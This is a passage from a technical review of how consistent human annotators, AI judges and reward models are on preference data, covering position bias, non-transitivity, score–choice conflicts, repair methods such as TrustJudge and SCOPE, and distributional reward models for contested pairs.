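### Whether inconsistent annotators are more lenient

The most striking claim in the study is that removing the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. It depends on a separate measure. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme:

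inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's scores within the theme / expected variance of a random set of the same annotator's scores

A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's scores vary as much within a theme as across all prompts. Annotators with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than annotators with ratios above it. The correlation between an annotator's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to be more lenient, so their inconsistency is not symmetric noise.

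The ratio involves no repeated questions. Prompts within a theme can differ in how harmful they are, and an annotator who notices this will get a higher ratio than one who gives them all the same score. Annotators who score near the top of the scale may also look consistent because they have no room to vary. Dividing by the annotator's own variance handles the simplest case, since someone who scores everything between 90 and 100 has little variance in both the numerator and the denominator. The division does not help when only the harmful prompts score near the top.

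Suppose two annotators each score five harmful prompts from one theme and five harmless prompts. The lenient one gives the harmful prompts 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and the harmless ones 0 to 40 in steps of ten. The strict one draws the same distinctions but would score every prompt 30 points higher if the scale didn't stop at 100. Because it does, the strict annotator gives the harmful prompts one 90 and four 100s. Within the theme, the lenient annotator's variance is 200 and the strict one's is 16. Over all ten prompts, the variances are 1,100 and 684, so the ratios of within-theme to overall variance are about 0.18 and 0.02. By this measure the strict annotator appears roughly eight times as consistent, although neither has contradicted themselves.

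Carelessness could produce the same correlation. An annotator who scores at random will average about 50, which looks lenient on prompts that most people score above 50. Nine of the 14 prompts in the seven similar pairs have averages above 50. On a set of mostly harmless prompts, the same annotator would look strict. Showing the same people both kinds of prompt more than once would test whether inconsistency itself goes with leniency, which the correlation alone can't show.

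The paper's abstract describes the 13 points as the shift caused by filtering, but they are the difference between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. In a simulation in the appendix, which uses panels of five annotators, the majority verdict changes on 17 prompts when the panel comes from the more consistent half and on 11 when it comes from the less consistent half. The paper does not reconcile these counts with the 18.6%. The simulation also did not include panels from a randomly chosen half, which would probably change some verdicts on close prompts too.

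### Replies to the objections

Ghafouri and colleagues consider inattention as a simpler explanation. They argue against it because inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and varies with the wording and content of prompts. However, someone can pass a few checks without reading every item, and tired annotators may well be most careless about greetings. Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, so they were little help in finding unreliable annotators.

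Another objection is that developers could handle inconsistency with a richer noise model, for example by giving each annotator a separate reliability in the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers accept that this is possible, but answer that a single noise term would treat a missing opinion the same way as an opinion that depends on wording, and that such models work badly when errors lean in one direction. The second point is only as strong as the evidence for leniency. The researchers also reply to the view that errors average out over many annotators. Independent errors do, but averaging would not remove a wording effect that pushes most people the same way, as in the reactor prompts.

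It is unknown whether this inconsistency harms a trained model. Ghafouri and colleagues ran no training experiment, and they call it an open question whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency improves a reward model.

They do suggest a cheap way to gather better evidence, which is to repeat 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5% of a job with 10,000 labels would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. But the proposed minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per annotator would identify only the least reliable people. For someone who gives the same answer 80% of the time, an estimate from 20 repeats has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

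### Scoring outputs and choosing between them

Changing the form of a question can also change the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1971 study of gambling by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic as an early example of preference reversal, in which people choose one option but assign a higher number to the other.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this with language-model outputs. They took 720 pairs from Anthropic's preference data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and recruited 33 annotators through a graduate computing course. Each annotator scored individual outputs from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same outputs in pairs, either choosing the better one or saying that neither was better. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

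An annotator's scores implied the same answer as their direct choice in 60% of cases. In 28%, one format gave a preference and the other a tie. In the remaining 12%, the annotator scored one output higher but chose the other. When two different annotators both chose directly, they gave the same answer about as often (59%) but picked opposite outputs more often (19%).

The study can't separate the effect of the format from ordinary unreliability, because nobody answered twice in the same format. The 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that a fair number of answers would have changed even if the format had stayed the same.

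The study also weakens the usual argument for comparisons, that people choose more consistently than they score. Weighted kappa between annotators was 0.48 for single scores and 0.43 for choices rated by strength of preference. Only about a quarter of the pairs on which annotators disagreed strongly in one format were also contentious in the other, so much of the disagreement does not come from the pair itself.

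Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, report a larger mismatch. On 500 pairs, the preferences implied by people's ratings differed from their direct choices 59% of the time. Most of these cases involved a tie in one format, and reversals made up 14% of all pairs. Thirteen annotators gave the ratings and a different thirteen made the choices, so the result mixes the effect of the format with disagreement between people and cannot show that anyone contradicted themselves. Even for two groups judging the same material, agreement was poor. They matched on 41% of pairs, compared with about 33% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of only 0.11.

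Annotators' explanations for a few pairs suggest that they attend to different things in the two tasks. For one pair, those choosing between the outputs preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those rating outputs singly marked the denser one down for its density. Bansal and colleagues also had people score both outputs side by side. The preferences implied by these scores differed from those implied by the single ratings 58% of the time, so the switch from scores to choices is not the only thing that matters, and seeing the alternative may also change the judgement.

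Whether people compare answers or rate them one at a time can affect which model appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI judge's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to select the best of 64 outputs from a language model. When people compared the selected outputs with a reference model's answers, the choice-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people rated the outputs one at a time, the gains were about 4 and 5 points, and the advantage of training on choices disappeared.

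## Tests of AI judges: swapped order, repeated runs and changed format

An AI judge retains no record of its earlier verdicts, so researchers can repeat the same question as often as they like, and they can do so cheaply. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built SAGE, a set of consistency tests in which each judge gives 19,500 verdicts. They estimate that a full run costs less than $7 with an inexpensive commercial model, while human experts would need about 100 days and $82,000 to make the same comparisons.

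The tests check whether a judge contradicts itself, so they can be run without knowing the correct answers. A judge that always picked the longer output would pass all of them, even if its choices were bad.

### Swapping the two outputs

To test for position bias, researchers ask the judge to compare the two necklace answers with the short one first, then ask again with the long one first. A consistent judge picks the same answer both times or calls a tie both times.

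Feng and colleagues had AI judges compare 1,120 pairs of outputs in both orders. The two verdicts conflicted on 76.2% of pairs for Llama3-8B, 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, counting a change between a choice and a tie as a conflict. A judge that chose at random among the two outputs and a tie would conflict with itself on 67% of pairs, the highest average rate possible for a judge that ignores position. Llama3-8B exceeded that rate, so the order must have influenced its choices.

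The main SAGE test has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs in both orders. The easy version uses answers from six models of widely differing ability, while the hard version takes all six from Gemini-2.5-Flash. The hard version is closer to training, where a judge often compares several outputs from the same policy.

| Judge | Conflicting verdicts, easy version | Conflicting verdicts, hard version |
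|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8.7% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Graduate students | 14.5% | 33.2% |

Feng and colleagues write in their abstract that Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 fail in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Their results support this for Gemini-2.5-Pro but not for GPT-5-Chat, which did worse on the hard version than the much smaller Qwen3-4B (38.8%). All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for the strongest current models.

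The students' 33.2% mixes position bias with ordinary disagreement between people. Twenty students judged a sample of 50 questions, and the researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different students so that nobody could rely on memory. Two students who disagree about the necklaces therefore count as a conflict even if neither would change their mind. For this reason, the figure can't show that Gemini-2.5-Pro is more consistent than an individual annotator. The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which 24 of 75 choices changed, is a closer human comparison, though it used different material.

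The position a judge favours can depend on the task. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six AI judges compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. When GPT-5.4-mini's verdict changed with the order, it favoured the first text in 97% of cases on the readability task and 3% on the essay task. Two Ministral models also favoured the first text on readability and the second on essays, while two Gemma models favoured the first text on both tasks. A developer therefore can't use the bias measured on one task to correct a judge's verdicts on another.

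### Repeating the same query

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and normally draws one at random, so an AI judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt. Developers control how random the choice is with a setting called temperature.

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how much judges' scores, rather than their choices, varied across repeated runs. Twelve judges scored preferred and rejected outputs for 5,000 prompts, ten times each, at a temperature of 0.7. The most stable judges gave their most common score in 70% to 80% of runs, and the least stable in 40% to 50%. If a judge gives its most common score 75% of the time, two runs will match 56% to 63% of the time, depending on how the other scores are spread.

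The judges scored the rejected outputs nearly as high as the preferred ones, so a one-point change in a score, such as from 7 to 8, could easily create or remove a preference, though it would not necessarily reverse one.

SAGE's swap test also picks up some of this randomness, because the judge samples a new answer when the order is swapped. Asking the judge twice in each order would separate the two effects, because conflicts between identical prompts come from randomness and any additional conflicts between swapped prompts come from position.

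Feng and colleagues repeated their whole test ten times with two Qwen judges, and the overall conflict rate varied by only a fraction of a percentage point. Individual verdicts may still have changed between runs, because the rate is an average over 9,750 pairs and changes in one direction can cancel changes in the other. A stable average is enough for comparing judges, but a training label usually depends on one or two verdicts.

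Setting the temperature to zero makes the model take the most probable word every time. This removes most of the variation between runs but doesn't make the judge more certain. A judge that gives the short necklace answer a 51% chance would choose it on every run.

### Comparing three outputs

Researchers test for non-transitivity by having a judge compare three outputs in pairs and checking whether its choices fit a single ranking. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using outputs from three models at a time on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of varied user instructions. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged its probabilities.

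With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the choices were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in ability, and on 8.5% when they were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 21% and 23% in every case, hardly better than the 25% expected from choosing at random. Three random choices have eight equally likely results, and two of those are cycles.

Xu and colleagues then separated out the instructions on which the order of the outputs had changed at least one of the three preferences. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, these made up over 96% of all instructions. For GPT-4-Turbo, non-transitive choices were much more common on these instructions, but they also occurred on those where order had changed none of the preferences. Position bias therefore accounts for some of the non-transitive choices, but not all of them.

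The researchers attribute the rest to the judge's own reasoning, in which it may apply different criteria to different pairs, as in the earlier cycle of three necklace answers. They did not observe these criteria, though, and small errors in judging nearly equal outputs could also produce cycles.

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) use a wider definition that counts two patterns as violations of transitivity. In one, A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C. In the other, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C do not tie. They tested sets of four and five outputs, and a set failed if it contained any violation. Among the four judges in their main test, the failure rate for sets of five ranged from 15% for Llama-3.1-70B to 55% for Llama-3.2-3B.

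These rates look high partly because a set of five contains ten groups of three, and a violation in any one group fails the whole set. If violations were independent, a 15% failure rate would mean that fewer than 2% of groups had a violation. Wang and colleagues also recorded a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order, and found that most violations involved ties.

A violation of transitivity that involves ties need not be an error. Suppose a judge can't tell a 50-word answer from a 60-word one in quality, or the 60-word one from a 70-word one, but can tell that the 50-word answer is better than the 70-word one. Brocai and Becker argue that such verdicts are sensible. Among their six judges, this pattern appeared in 4% to 29% of groups of three answers, depending on the judge and the task, while true cycles made up 0.0% of groups for every judge on both tasks. The rate of non-transitivity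 correlated strongly with the rate of conflicts after swapping (0.93), so the two tests largely measured the same weakness.

Xu and colleagues probably found more cycles because they averaged probabilities and so recorded few ties. A judge that leaned 51% towards one output counted as having chosen it, and such slight leanings can easily form a cycle. The difference between true cycles and near-ties matters for training because no set of scores can reproduce a true cycle, while scores that are close together can represent near-ties quite well.

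SAGE's second measure, the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking, also mostly reflects position bias. On the hard version, an average of 4.08 of Gemini-2.5-Pro's 30 verdicts per question would have to change. Its verdicts conflict on 25.0% of the 15 pairs, and each of those pairs needs at least one change, which makes at least 3.75 changes per question. Other kinds of contradiction therefore account for only about 0.3 changes.

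### Comparing scores with choices

Another test has a judge score two outputs separately and then choose between them. Wang and colleagues count a conflict if the higher-scoring output does not win the comparison, or if the scores are equal and the judge still picks a winner. The four judges in their main test had conflicts on between 23% and 37% of pairs.

Equal scores make some of these conflicts almost unavoidable. A judge may slightly favour the short necklace answer but give both answers a 4, because a five-point scale is too coarse to show the difference. In the study by Girrbach and colleagues, Llama3-70B gave both outputs the same score on about 43% of pairs, and InternLM2.5-20B did so on 69%.

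Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5-Chat's scores and choices agreed on 77.7% of pairs in the easy version of SAGE and 41.5% in the hard version. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the fewest conflicts in the swap test, but its scores and choices agreed on only 68.5% of the easy pairs and 32.5% of the hard ones. A judge that is stable under one test can be unreliable under another. People are also inconsistent across formats. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment, annotators gave matching answers in the two formats 60% of the time.

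### When a changed verdict matters

Brocai and Becker accept that AI judges contradict themselves but argue that the usual tests exaggerate the harm. Most contradictions occur on pairs of nearly equal quality, where even a judge that behaved exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes would often change its verdict. If two outputs have equal scores, two independent verdicts will conflict half the time. A score gap of 1.1, as in the earlier necklace example, gives a conflict rate of 37.5%, and a gap of 3 gives 9%.

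A wrong verdict on a close pair also does little damage to a ranking. If Δ is the gap between the scores, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts differ by exactly that amount:

log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ) = Δ

For the necklace pair, the two possible labels give losses of 0.29 and 1.39, a difference of 1.1. When the difference is close to zero, both labels fit the scores almost equally well, and changing the label hardly affects the ranking. When the difference is 3, the wrong label is strong evidence against the correct order.

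Brocai and Becker simulated judges that each agreed with human choices on 60% of pairs but differed in which pairs they got wrong. The final ranking was less like the human one when more of the mistakes fell on pairs whose two items differed greatly in quality.

They then tested the six real judges, which included GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, on 200 texts for each task. Teachers had compared the readability texts in pairs, and human raters had scored the essays from 1 to 6. The judges compared the texts in both orders, and the researchers fitted a ranking to their verdicts. On readability, the results were:

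| Judge | Same verdict after swapping, all pairs | Closest quarter of pairs | Farthest quarter of pairs | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 0.76 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |

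Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs, yet it ranked the texts about as well as GPT-5.4-nano, which kept its verdict on 78%. Each text appeared in many comparisons, so the few stable verdicts on very different texts were enough to rank the texts roughly.

Across the 12 combinations of judge and task, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the farthest pairs, 0.56 with consistency on all pairs, and 0.25 with consistency on the closest pairs. Only the correlation of 0.90 was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But with only 12 results from six judges, the correlation of 0.56 could well be real. Developers also need a human ranking to identify the farthest pairs, and they often use an AI judge because they don't have such a ranking.

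Evidence from rankings of language models mostly supports the argument. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models by comparing each with one fixed opponent, then repeated this with each model as the opponent. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in every ranking. The standard AlpacaEval ranking, which corrects for output length, still had a correlation of 0.950 with the ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers. Comparing every model with every other raised the correlation only to 0.964.

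In SAGE, by contrast, Feng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 across 13 judges between the rate of conflicts after swapping and the rate of errors on questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark with known preferred answers. The two findings are compatible because the 13 judges differed widely in ability, and weak judges tend to be both inconsistent and wrong. An error rate also counts every pair equally, while a ranking depends mainly on pairs whose members are far apart.

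In some ways, the error rate on single comparisons matters more for preference training than for ranking. A ranking can correct one bad verdict because it compares the same text many times, but a preference dataset may contain each output only once. A reward model can still average over similar pairs, so random errors need not ruin it. Close pairs are likely to be more common in training than in Brocai and Becker's experiment, because the outputs often come from the same policy.

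A consistent error on close pairs may do more harm in training than a random one. Brocai and Becker point out that a judge can still produce a good ranking if it is accurate on distant pairs but decides close ones by length. If such a judge supplied training labels, the policy could learn that the longer answer wins whenever quality is similar. Brocai and Becker did not test the effect on training, and they acknowledge that results from school texts may not apply to settings such as question answering. They also expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve.

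### Repairs to the verdict

The usual fix for position bias is to ask the judge in both orders and average the two answers, or call a tie if they conflict. Xu and colleagues found that averaging reduced non-transitivity by 17% to 44% for GPT-4-Turbo, compared with choosing one order at random, but slightly increased it for GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers depended so much on position that they mostly cancelled out when averaged, leaving preferences close to 50%.

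Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, tested four open-weight judges on human-labelled pairs from three benchmarks. Judging each pair in both orders improved accuracy in every case, by 0.1 to 5 percentage points. However, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 judges on a part of the LLMBar benchmark where the output that looks better on the surface is the worse one. Averaging over both orders lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 45.6%, because position bias had partly hidden a bias towards length.

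**Using the whole probability distribution.** A judge that assigns 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a 5 reports a 4, and so does one that assigns 90% to a 4 and 10% to a 3. Their probability-weighted averages, 4.4 and 3.9, show that the first judge rated the output higher. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the average with the most likely verdict on two benchmarks and found the average more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

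TrustJudge applies the same idea to both formats. For scores, the judge rates each answer out of 100, and TrustJudge averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. For choices, it adds up the probabilities of each verdict over both orders and takes the verdict with the largest total. Suppose the judge gives the short necklace answer 80% and the long one 10% in one order, then 35% and 45% in the other. The judge prefers a different answer in each order, so a rule that records conflicts as ties would call this a tie, but the totals of 115 and 55 favour the short answer.

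| Judge | Scores and choices in conflict, before and after | Sets of five with a violation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 54.7% → 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% → 23.8% | 37.0% → 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 24.3% → 6.0% |

Part of this improvement follows from the definitions, because the method produces far fewer ties and ties caused most of the violations. If A ties with B, B ties with C and A beats C, breaking both ties by coin toss would leave a cycle only one time in four, so the violation would usually disappear without any improvement in the judge. Wang and colleagues also report that agreement with the reference choices rose by 1 to 7 points, but their measure counts a tie as wrong whenever the reference choice is not a tie, so replacing ties with guesses would also raise agreement.

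There is better evidence that the probabilities contain real information. On RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark used with SAGE, Wang, Zhang and Choi examined pairs in which a judge's most likely score was the same for both outputs. The probability-weighted average score favoured the correct output in 72% of these pairs for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

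TrustJudge's benefit for training is less certain. Wang and colleagues used DPO to train two small models on preferences derived from the old and new scores. The models' length-corrected win rates were 19.1% and 16.8% with the old scores, and 20.5% and 18.5% with the new ones. Differences of under two points on a test of 805 questions could easily be due to chance.

Asking AI judges to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict has mixed effects. Xu and colleagues found that it reduced position bias but increased non-transitivity. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that it narrowed the judge's probability distribution. When judges gave scores and the researchers averaged over that distribution, leaving out the reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons. When judges named the better output instead, reasoning usually helped.

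Feng and colleagues had the judge write one list of criteria for each question and use it for every pair of answers. This reduced conflicts between verdicts when the answers were swapped by 16.1%, and the number of changes needed for a consistent ranking by 11.0%. They conclude that without such a list, judges change their criteria from one pair to the next. But in the swap test the judge sees the same two answers both times, so a change of criteria between pairs can't explain those conflicts. The list may have helped by giving the judge something definite to check.

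Combining several judges helped less. On the hard version of SAGE, a panel of three strong models had a conflict rate of 24.5%, compared with 25.0% for its best member. When copies of one small Qwen model debated each other, the conflict rate rose from 38.6% to 65.1%.

A judge model may compute useful information that its verdict doesn't reflect. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a judge's internal activations, to predict human labels. On the difficult LLMBar pairs, the probe was right 84.6% of the time, compared with 45.6% for the judges' own verdicts.

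Length could explain much of this gain, since a rule that always picked the shorter output would be right 79.9% of the time on these pairs. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe was still right 68.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. Across eight benchmarks, the full probe was right 72.1% of the time on average, compared with 62.5% for the verdicts averaged over both orders. On Anthropic's preference data, however, the probe did slightly worse than the verdicts. It also needs human labels for training and access to the model's internals, which companies rarely provide for commercial models.

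**Declining to judge.** SCOPE lets the judge abstain when it is unsure. The method averages the probability of preferring one output over both orders and converts the average, p, into an uncertainty score:

s = −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

The uncertainty is highest, at 0.69, when p is one half. If a judge gives the short necklace answer a 90% chance when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, p is 0.60 and the uncertainty is 0.67. If the chances are 90% and 80%, p is 0.85 and the uncertainty is 0.42.

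A developer then uses pairs with human labels to decide how much uncertainty to accept. For a target error rate of 10%, SCOPE takes the highest uncertainty threshold at which the number of errors is at least one below a tenth of the accepted verdicts. With 500 accepted verdicts, that allows 49 errors, which leaves room for an error on the next, unseen pair. If new pairs come from the same source as the labelled ones, the expected error rate among accepted verdicts will not exceed 10%.

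Badshah and colleagues met this 10% target on all three benchmarks, but sometimes had to discard most of the verdicts. On MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B was wrong 27% of the time when it answered everything, and SCOPE kept only 25% of its verdicts. For Llama-3.1-70B, SCOPE kept 54%. With a 5% target, it kept 2% of Qwen's verdicts and 7% of Llama's. On RewardBench, where the judges were more accurate, SCOPE kept between 59% and 98% at the 10% target.

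An error here means disagreement with the recorded human label, and Badshah and colleagues left out ties, so the guarantee does not cover cases in which the label is doubtful. The judge is also likely to abstain most often on close pairs, so a preference dataset made from the accepted verdicts would contain mostly easy comparisons. By Brocai and Becker's argument, a ranking would lose little without the close pairs, but a reward model would be trained on few examples of the fine distinctions it has to make between outputs from a single policy.

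## How reward models treat pairs on which people disagree

A reward model passes several of the tests that AI judges fail. It gives the same prompt and output the same score every time. It scores each output separately, so it has no position bias, and its choices cannot form a cycle because the scores put the outputs in order.

Researchers can learn more by checking how much higher a reward model scores one output than the other when people are split, whether a second reward model gives similar scores, and whether rewording the prompt changes the ranking.

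### Score gaps on contested pairs

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model can represent uncertainty about a pair only by giving the two outputs similar scores. If three in four annotators prefer one output, its score should be about 1.1 higher than the other's. If nearly everyone prefers it, the gap should be much larger. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models' score gaps differ in this way.

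They trained Bradley-Terry models, based on Llama-3-8B, on MultiPref and on HelpSteer2. One version used a single combined label for each pair, and the other used every annotator's vote as a separate example. They also trained regression models on HelpSteer2 to predict the one-to-five ratings directly. They tested each model on 500 held-out pairs. Two large public reward models, Skywork-27B and Nemotron-70B, were tested only on MultiPref because both had been trained on HelpSteer2.

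| Reward model | Test data | Measure | Annotators agree on a winner | Most annotators call a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | MultiPref | Probability | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | MultiPref | Probability | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Skywork-27B | MultiPref | Probability | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Nemotron-70B | MultiPref | Score gap | 7.33 | 3.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | HelpSteer2 | Probability | 0.75 | 0.67 |
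| Bradley-Terry, every vote | HelpSteer2 | Probability | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Regression, combined labels | HelpSteer2 | Score gap | 1.57 | 0.86 |
| Regression, every vote | HelpSteer2 | Score gap | 0.68 | 0.34 |

The figures show how strongly each model favoured the output it scored higher, whether or not people agreed with it, so the lowest possible probability is 0.50. Score gaps are comparable only within a row, because each model has its own scale.

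Training on every vote made the models less decisive on both ties and clear preferences. On MultiPref, the drops from 0.79 to 0.67 and from 0.66 to 0.58 each mean that the score gap roughly halved. The regression model's gaps shrank by more than half in both columns.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward gaps on diverging pairs are similar to those on pairs with an agreed winner, even after training on every vote. The regression model with combined labels fits this conclusion only loosely. Its average gap was 1.22 on all diverging pairs and 1.34 on those where each output had someone who significantly preferred it. The 1.22 is about halfway between the 0.86 for ties and the 1.57 for agreed winners, so this model separated the outputs somewhat less when people disagreed than when they agreed on a winner.

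A large gap on a diverging pair isn't always a mistake. Three votes to one is a real majority, and the combined labels used to train a reward model omit the dissenting vote. The gap is harder to defend when both outputs are equally good. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 102 prompts that have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To do well, a reward model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the scores of the correct answers must differ by less than the margin between correct and incorrect ones. A model that gave "red" 3.0, "green" 1.0 and "brown" 0.5 would meet the first condition but not the second. Training on these scores would push the policy more strongly towards always answering "red" than away from wrong answers.

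Malik and colleagues list 21 leading models, including some AI judges, whose scores on this part of the benchmark range from 67 to 91 out of 100. The best reward model overall, a Skywork model based on Llama 3.1, scores 81. These questions have answers that anyone can check, so the test covers only the simplest kind of tie and can't show how a reward model should score two good answers about necklaces.

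### Predicting a spread of opinions

A single score has no room for the difference between an output that everyone finds acceptable and one that half of people love and half dislike. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a distributional reward model, which predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each output. The difference between two outputs' rewards then follows a normal distribution:

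r_A − r_B ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

The correlation ρ reflects that someone who likes one of two similar outputs will probably like the other. During training, ρ depends on the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. A reward difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted shares of these labels match the annotators' votes.

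Suppose the short necklace answer has a mean 0.5 higher than the long one, and ρ is zero. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the model predicts that half of annotators will slightly prefer the short answer and half will call a tie. If both are 1.0, it predicts that 24% will significantly prefer the short answer, 26% will slightly prefer it, 26% will call a tie and 24% will prefer the long answer. A Bradley-Terry model with a gap of 0.5 would make the same prediction in both cases.

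To find contested pairs, the researchers calculated |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), choosing λ on separate data. The value is low when the predicted spreads are large compared with the gap between the means. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small gap between the two scores as the sign of disagreement.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) here measures how well each model detects contested pairs, those in which each output had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. It is the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair scores higher on the model's measure of disagreement than a randomly chosen pair from the rest. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Accuracy is how often each model correctly predicted individual annotators' choices.

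| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-27B | 65.1% | 0.494 | – | – |
| Nemotron-70B | 63.8% | 0.400 | – | – |
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Regression, combined labels | – | – | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Regression, every vote | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
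| Earlier mean-and-variance method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| New mean-and-variance method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted distribution of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 0.16, which matches two comparisons, 0.615 against 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.648 against 0.489 on HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 gain comes from a different distributional model, which predicts how likely an output is to receive each rating from one to five and looks for outputs likely to get both ones and fives. The mean-and-variance model improved on the ordinary models by only about 0.09 on HelpSteer2.

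The earlier method, proposed by other researchers in 2023, uses only the direction of each preference. Its loss depends on the mean gap divided by the spread, so a large gap with a large spread can give the same loss as a small gap with a small spread. The new method removes this ambiguity by using fixed thresholds for ties and slight preferences, which may be why it predicts choices so much better.

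Part of the 0.16 improvement comes from the low starting point. An AUROC below 0.5 means the measure tends to rank pairs in the wrong order. Nemotron-70B scored 0.400 because its gaps tended to be larger on contested pairs than on the rest. Treating a large gap as the sign of disagreement would therefore have given 0.600, close to the new method's 0.615. Each MultiPref figure also has a margin of error of around ±0.08, because only about 55 of the 500 pairs are expected to be strongly contested.

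An AUROC of 0.615 is also too low for reliable filtering. If the model's measure follows bell curves of equal width for contested and other pairs, a threshold that wrongly flags a fifth of the other pairs will catch only a third of the contested ones. Since 11% of MultiPref pairs are strongly contested, only about 17% of the flagged pairs would be strongly contested. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because four votes are a poor guide to how divided people are. If opinion were split three to one on every pair, which pairs looked contested would depend only on chance, and no model could achieve an AUROC better than 0.5.

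Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could use the predicted spread to remove contested pairs or handle them differently in training. They did not train a policy this way, so the benefit is untested.

### AI judges on the same pairs

AI judges can declare a tie, which a Bradley-Terry model can only approximate by giving both responses similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested an AI judge on the same kinds of pairs, using the Arena-Hard benchmark's prompt, and counted how often it picked a winner.

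| Annotators' votes | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most call a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| All diverging pairs | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge named a winner about as often when people strongly disagreed as when they agreed, but less often when people saw no difference between the outputs. This makes sense if the judge mainly detects whether the outputs differ noticeably. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues likewise distinguish prompts that have several correct answers from outputs that people can't easily tell apart. Both can produce split votes, but only outputs that are hard to tell apart give a judge an obvious reason to call a tie.

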